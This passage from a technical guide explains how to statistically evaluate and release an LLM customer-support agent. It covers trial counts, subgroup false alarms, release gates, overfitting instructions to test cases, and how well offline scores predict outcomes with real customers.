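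Suppose earlier versions suggest a D of 0.02, and both versions have a W of 0.125. To detect a change of three percentage points with five trials per case, the shop needs 7.85 × (0.02 + 0.05) / 0.0009, or 611 cases. It has 200, so it can instead solve the formula for the smallest change it can detect with that many cases.

| Trials per case | Smallest detectable change, 200 cases | Cases needed to detect 3 points |
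|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 points | 2,355 |
| 5 | 5.2 points | 611 |
| 25 | 3.4 points | 262 |

Extra trials help much more here than they did with the forecast, because two versions of one agent tend to fail the same cases. D is therefore small, and most of the uncertainty comes from random variation between runs. If the shop only wants to know whether version 43 is better on these 200 cases, D drops out of the calculation, and the shop can detect a change of 2.0 points with 25 trials.

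Wang also found, in data on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that run-to-run variation in paired comparisons was usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to count as different if a tester runs each model once and ignores the pairing. With pairing and enough repeated runs, the gap needed falls to two to four points. Wang's data came from tests of whether answers were correct, so the pattern may not hold for scores of qualities such as tone or politeness.

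Wang also gives a rule of thumb for comparing two models' published scores when each comes from a single run. The standard error of the difference is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is either model's score and n is the number of cases. At 75% on 200 cases, that is 3.1 points, so a reader should be doubtful about gaps of less than six points.

Other studies count complete runs of a fixed suite. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated from their 500 coding problems that detecting a five-point improvement takes two runs of each agent, a two-point improvement about nine, and a one-point improvement 36. This assumes a typical spread of 1.5 points between runs. For the steadiest agent in the study, with a spread of 0.7 points, eight runs would be enough to detect a one-point improvement. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated a single task with coding agents, so it had no other cases to average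 over. It needed about 21 runs of each version to detect a model upgrade and 39 to 113 to tell different agents apart.

Miller's example needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, even with no run-to-run variation, because it compares two models that differ much more from question to question. Miller therefore suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test. A company choosing between two suppliers' models will probably need more cases than it needs to check an edit to its own instructions.

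### Forty subgroups

Suppose the shop labels its 200 cases by kind of request, with 40 labels of five cases each, and compares two versions that are equally good. If it tests every label at the 5% level, it should expect two false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, if the labels are independent. An engineer who looks for the worst label will therefore nearly always find an apparent problem, even though neither version is worse.

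Pass rates for small groups of cases also vary widely between runs. With five cases, five trials and a typical mix of steady and unsteady cases, the standard error of the difference between two runs is about 10 points. The pass rate for gift refunds could therefore fall by 20 points with no change in the agent.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each label's result would then need a probability below 0.125%, which takes a drop of about 32 points. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, but the shop would usually miss a real drop of 20 points.

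Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine results from several groups. A pooled test treats all the cases as one set and works best when a change affects everything. Fisher's method combines the groups' separate probabilities into one. The third test uses only the largest drop in any group. A program replaces every changed verdict with a coin toss, records the largest drop, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real drop is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is a poor explanation. This test suits the shop, which worries that an edit has broken one kind of request. Kübler and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when any of the three tests does, but this can push the false alarm rate as high as 15%.

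The shop can also use the 40 comparisons to identify the suspicious group and then test that group again. Running the five gift refund cases another 25 times with each version takes 250 trials, costs about $53 at the earlier estimate and lowers the standard error to about 4.5 points. The shop should leave the original trials out of the new test, since it picked this group because those trials looked bad.

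Testing every night creates the same problem over time. The difference between two nightly runs of the same agent has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the score will fall by more than 3.1 points from one night to the next about nine times a year by chance. After such a drop, the shop should rerun the suite before anyone rewrites the instructions.

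## Deciding on release and keeping the suite useful

Version 43 scored 80% where version 42 scored 75%, and the paired test suggests that the improvement is real, but that doesn't settle whether the shop should release version 43. The shop needs a minimum score, a rule that a new version be no worse than the current one, and separate limits for the worst mistakes, because each can let through an agent that another would stop.

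### Ninety percent, with wrongful refunds

ServiceNow bases its release advice on the percentage of tasks an agent completes. By default, the advice is "Proceed with confidence" at 90% or above and "Deploy with caution" at 70–89%. ServiceNow recommends an investigation at 50–69% and "Do not deploy" below 50%.

Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 refund requests of €38. The first gets 900 right and wrongly pays the other 100, which costs the shop €3,800. The second gets 850 right and passes the other 150 to the shop's staff. The first agent's score falls in the band for confidence, and the second's falls in the band for caution. ServiceNow's customers can move the thresholds, but no threshold would favour the second agent, because wrongful refunds and handovers count equally as failures in the percentage.

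Rasa's *AI agent release criteria*, a guide for product managers, gives the example of a fictional travel assistant that completes 45 of 50 tasks. Two of the five failures are time-outs at the booking service, two are answers based on the wrong policy, and one is a failure to establish the customer's identity. The time-outs may be acceptable in a small pilot if customers have another way to book. The identity failure should block the affected action until someone investigates it. Rasa also advises teams to set their criteria before they see the results and to record any later change to a threshold as a new decision.

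Salesforce's *Why Technical Accuracy is the Wrong Metric for Agent Success* sorts failures into three tiers. A failure that breaks trust, such as a confident but outdated answer about a contract, blocks deployment or takes a live agent offline. A misunderstanding, such as ignoring what the user has said, stops a pilot from expanding. Friction, such as a long block of text on a phone, "blocks adoption", which is more a prediction about users than a release rule.

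Paying a stranger clearly belongs in the top tier, but the shop should put few other errors there. Salesforce puts every factual error in its top tier. An agent that made one factual error per 1,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of making at least one in 5,000 trials, so it would almost never pass.

### Salesforce's 75% target

A threshold also depends on what counts as a pass. Stauber, who leads the team responsible for answer quality on Salesforce's help site, reports that the site's agent scored 60% in October 2025, against a goal of 75%, and later reached 76%. The agent's first answer to a question passes only if it is relevant, correct and complete by criteria experts wrote for that question. In one illustrative example, an answer about tying shoes is complete only if it covers shoes without laces.

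Some of the 24% of answers that failed were "false failures", where the answer was right and the criteria, the tool or the reviewer was at fault. Stauber considers the target high because some customers make small talk or immediately ask for a support case. The team also looks at how many problems the agent resolves and how many it escalates. A pass covers only the first answer, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the conversation went well.

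Salesforce's *Is Your Agent Production-Ready?* suggests a pass rate close to 100% for choosing the right topic and actions, and perhaps 70–85% for qualities that an LLM judges, though it offers no data for that range. Its more useful suggestion is to measure how accurately people do the same task and aim to match them. If the shop's staff handle 88% of the same requests correctly, the shop has a reason to set the agent's minimum pass rate near 88%.

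### Weighting by real traffic

The shop's 75% comes from a suite in which half the cases are refund requests, though most of the shop's customers want something else. The table breaks down the invented results by type of request.

| Request | Cases | Pass rate | Share of suite | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 100 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Order change | 60 | 95% | 30% | 60% |
| Complaint | 40 | 82.5% | 20% | 20% |

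Weighting each pass rate by its share of customers gives

0.20 × 60% + 0.60 × 95% + 0.20 × 82.5% = 85.5%

This is a better forecast of how many customers the agent will serve well. But it corrects only for the mix of the three groups, so if the refund cases in the suite are harder than ordinary refund requests, the forecast is still too low.

The two averages can also move in opposite directions after a change. Suppose an edit raises the pass rate on order changes to 100% but lowers it on refunds to 55%. The weighted rate rises to 87.5%, while the unweighted rate falls to 74%. More customers get what they asked for, but more refunds go wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a failed refund is compared with a failed order change, which neither average takes into account.

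Weighting test cases by how common each request is can hide failures on rare requests. Suppose one customer in 500 asks for a refund on somebody else's order, and an edit makes the agent go from always refusing to always paying. The weighted pass rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice, but at 10,000 conversations a month the shop would make 20 wrongful payments. It should therefore report the unweighted numbers of violations and attempts for such cases separately. A severity average such as Rabanser and colleagues' harm score can't replace these counts, because it can get worse when minor violations disappear.

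### Perfect runs and second chances

Software can enforce a release rule automatically. Salesforce's *AI Agents Are Advancing Rapidly… Is Your Testing Strategy Keeping Up?* (2026) describes quality gates that block a deployment until a test suite passes. If the shop required every case to succeed, as programmers do with ordinary software tests, even a very good agent would rarely get through. With 200 cases that each succeed 99% of the time, the chance of a perfect run is

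0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. To pass 95% of the time, the agent would have to succeed in 99.97% of trials.

If the shop gives each case three attempts and accepts any success, it removes the false alarms, but a case that fails half the time now passes with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. This measures pass@3, which overstates how reliable the agent is for Mara, who gets only one conversation.

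Running every case many times and allowing a few failures works much better. The table compares the three rules.

| Rule for each case | All 200 cases pass, if each succeeds 99% of the time | A case that succeeds 80% of the time passes | A case that succeeds 50% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success in one trial | 13% | 80% | 50% |
| One success in three trials | 99.98% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
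| At least 22 successes in 25 trials | 98% | 23% | less than 0.01% |

The last rule needs 5,000 trials, which the shop already runs before a release. After smaller changes, it can watch the average. Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend this for Google's coding agents in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. They advise against blocking a change because of a single noisy run and prefer to follow pass rates from larger batches over time. They think a suite's main purpose is to give developers confidence that a change hasn't made the agent worse.

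### A release rule for the shop

The shop could combine these ideas into four checks, with limits that it sets before the test. The limits here are invented.

| Check | Trials | Version 43 passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Severe violations | 300 different attempts to get a wrongful refund, once each, plus all other trials | Nobody finds a confirmed violation |
| Steady cases | The 100 cases that version 42 always passes, 25 times each | Every case succeeds at least 22 times |
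| Change from version 42 | All 200 cases, 25 times with each version | The 95% interval for the change lies entirely above −2 points |
| Minimum level | The same trials of version 43 | The pass rate weighted by traffic is at least 80% |

A person should read any transcript flagged for a severe violation, because the grader may be wrong. Even after 300 attempts without a violation, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, so the shop should also block unauthorised refunds in the refund tool itself.

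The third check is stricter than a ban on significant declines. *AgentAssay* (2026), on regression testing for agents, defines a regression as a statistically significant decline in quality. If that were the only release rule, a worse version would be more likely to pass the less it was tested. If the shop ran its 200 cases only once with each version, it would miss a real decline of five points about 70% of the time and release the worse version. Requiring the whole interval to lie above −2 means the team needs evidence that the new version is less than two points worse. With 25 trials per case, a version as good as the old one passes about 81% of the time, and one that is two points worse passes 2.5% of the time. With five trials, the equally good version would pass only 24% of the time, so the nightly run is too small for this check.

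The minimum level is necessary because small declines add up. Five releases in a row could each lose 1.5 points and still pass the third check, leaving the agent 7.5 points worse. The shop can also apply the minimum to its first release, when it has no earlier agent to compare with.

Some results call for a third option besides accepting or rejecting a version. Maiorano (2026) describes a gate that chooses between promoting a version, holding it and rolling it back. The gate checks five measures separately, including task success, speed and the pass rate on safety tests. Over 38 test runs of a marketing assistant, it flagged two versions for rollback. The shop could hold a version when the interval for the change extends on both sides of −2, then run a second batch of a size fixed in advance. If it kept adding trials until the version passed, it would eventually accept a worse version by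 chance.

### Capability and regression suites

The second check leaves out the shop's unsteady cases because they would make it fail at every release. Anthropic similarly separates two kinds of suite. A capability suite contains tasks the agent still struggles with, so its pass rate starts low and has room to rise. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop means something has broken. The video-editing company Descript, for example, regularly runs one suite for quality and another for regressions.

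Cases can move from one suite to the other as the agent improves, which Anthropic calls graduating. One perfect night is too little evidence to graduate a case. A case that succeeds half the time passes all five nightly trials about once in 32 nights, so under that rule it would have a 61% chance of graduating within 30 nights, and would then cause false alarms. The 25 trials the shop runs before a release are a safer basis for the decision.

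When an agent passes every solvable case in a capability suite, the suite is saturated and can no longer show improvement. Progress is hard to see even before then, because an agent that halves its failures by going from 98% to 99% passes only two more cases out of 200. The code review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests allowed one attempt at short coding problems and missed the model's gains on longer work. Qodo then built a new set of agent tests. The shop can also build new tests, using longer conversations or combinations of rules that it has tested only separately.

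### Tuning to known cases

A rising score can also mean that engineers have fitted the instructions to the test. If they read every failed refund case and add a sentence to fix each one, the agent may pass those cases without getting better at refunds in general. This is called overfitting. The usual remedy is to hold some cases back and never use them to guide changes.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured the effect with a language model that rewrote another model's instructions. In the 17 runs that ended with new instructions, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the cases used to choose between versions and 5.2 points on held-out cases. In one run, on whether courtroom statements count as hearsay, accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on the 25 selection cases and from 71.4% to 73.5% on 49 held-out cases. The new instructions fixed seven held-out cases and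 broke six. In a separate experiment, accuracy reached 95.3% when the researchers let the model learn from the test cases, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them.

Part of the gap comes from picking the version with the best score. Suppose the shop runs ten versions of its instructions once on each of 40 cases with the usual mix, and every version has a true pass rate of 75%. The best of the ten will score about 84% on average, purely by luck. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) attributes its own gap mainly to this effect. It chose the best instructions using 24 cases and a noisy judge. On 500 held-out cases about other topics, the gain was smaller but still clear, from 0.702 to 0.781. Luck can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of instructions each got 16 of 24 development cases right, then differed by 8.34 points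 on 120 held-out cases.

The shop could hold back 60 of its 200 cases, keeping all versions of one scenario on the same side of the split. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that freezes the split at the start and shows only the tuning cases to the models that rewrite the instructions. It raises a warning when the score improves on those cases but not on the held-out ones. That warning is unreliable for small suites. Several of the suites in the paper have 16 to 19 cases, so the held-out score can stay the same because too few cases are available to change it. Even with 60 cases and 25 trials each, the shop could measure a change on the held-out set only to within about 2.5 points.

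Once an engineer has read the transcript of a held-out case and changed the instructions in response, that case belongs with the tuning cases, and the shop needs a new held-out case to replace it.

### New cases and broken comparisons

When a customer complains that the live agent refused a valid refund, the shop can turn the failure into a test case. It has to remove her personal details, rebuild the order in the test database and have the policy's owner confirm the right answer. It should then run the case several times with the current version, because if the agent fails only one time in ten, a single successful run after the fix proves little. A copy of the case with the order just past the refund deadline tests whether the fix has made the agent approve refunds it should refuse.

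Conversations that look successful can also supply test cases. When Salesforce reviewed transcripts of interactions logged as successful, it found that nearly one in seven had failed the user, for example because the agent was too slow or its answer was too hard to verify. It recommends starting by reviewing 50 "successful" sessions. New features need test cases too. Before Salesforce put its help agent into the Slack help portal, Stauber's team wrote 96 questions for it. The agent had to match its usual score on these questions, which the team then added to the regular suite it runs twice a month.

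Every addition to the suite makes the new score harder to compare with the old one. If the shop adds 20 recent failures that its agent passes 10% of the time, the pass rate falls from 75% to 69% even though the agent hasn't changed. The suite behind Stauber's figures also grew, from about a hundred questions to several hundred, so some of the rise from 60% to 76% may come from a different mix of questions.

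The shop can number its suites and run the current agent on both the old and the new one before changing anything else. That makes 69% the new starting point. A set of perhaps 100 cases, edited only when the policy changes, can show the trend over several years. If the refund window shrinks from 30 days to 14, some expected answers become wrong, so even this set needs a new number.

A change to the simulator or the judge needs the same treatment, because either can change the score by itself, as Seshadri and colleagues found for simulators. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the digital bank Nubank keeps a separate baseline for each agent model and reruns the full suite before switching models.

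### Do offline scores predict results with customers?

Nubank also has some of the most relevant evidence on whether this testing leads to better results for customers. It releases only versions that do at least as well as the current one in offline tests, which don't involve live customers. Gupta and colleagues compared the offline failure rates of successive versions of a card delivery agent with customer satisfaction after release, measured by how likely customers were to recommend the service. The two best versions had cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 points, and satisfaction rose by up to 37 points. Satisfaction hardly rose with a version that had made almost no improvement offline.

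The comparison covers about ten versions of one agent, and later versions also gained new tools, such as one for reissuing a card. Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that the size of an offline gain poorly predicts the size of the real gain. For debt management, the failure rate fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40 points. For credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 11 and 15 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5 points.

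Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, ran a stricter test at Meta. They fixed their scoring method in advance and compared its predictions with later experiments that randomly assigned real users to different versions of an assistant. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted changes that proved right with the share of real changes that the method caught. On 113 comparisons from eight experiments, the raw offline score had an F1 of 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times. A formula fitted to earlier experiments had an F1 of 81.1% and never predicted the wrong direction.

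Nearly all of that improvement came from comparisons between models of different capability, where the formula could use the models' known ranking. When both versions were at the same capability level, as they would be after an edit to the shop's instructions, F1 rose only from 63.0% to 66.7%, which could be chance. The experiments also measured engagement. The underlying classifier predicts whether a user returns within six hours, and a customer who returns to a support agent that soon may still have the same problem.

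In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI took the openings of recent ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply and counted how often it misbehaved. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

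The method predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. It predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mostly to differences between the test environment and the real one, and they still consider stress tests crucial for rare, severe failures. The shop could replay the openings of its own customers' conversations in the same way, but it would have to restore each order to its state at the time.

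Even a correct forecast of the pass rate may not match what customers think. When Zhou and colleagues had people play τ-bench's customers, the participants judged 33% of the conversations that passed the automatic check to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of those that failed it to be successful. Some of the benchmark's expected answers were wrong, and customers can't see every mistake in a database. For example, a stranger who received Mara's €38 by mistake would also call the conversation a success. The shop needs both the automatic check and customers' ratings, because the refunds table doesn't record whether Mara found the conversation exhausting.

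Nubank first releases new versions to 1% to 5% of its customers. If the shop sent 5% of its 10,000 monthly conversations to version 43, that version would handle 500 in the first month, enough for the shop to notice a large drop in quality. Only about one of them would involve a request for a refund on somebody else's order, so the trial release can't replace the 300 severe test cases. The shop should write down its forecast before the release, then have people grade a random sample of the live conversations by the same criteria. After several releases, it will know how far off its forecasts tend to be.
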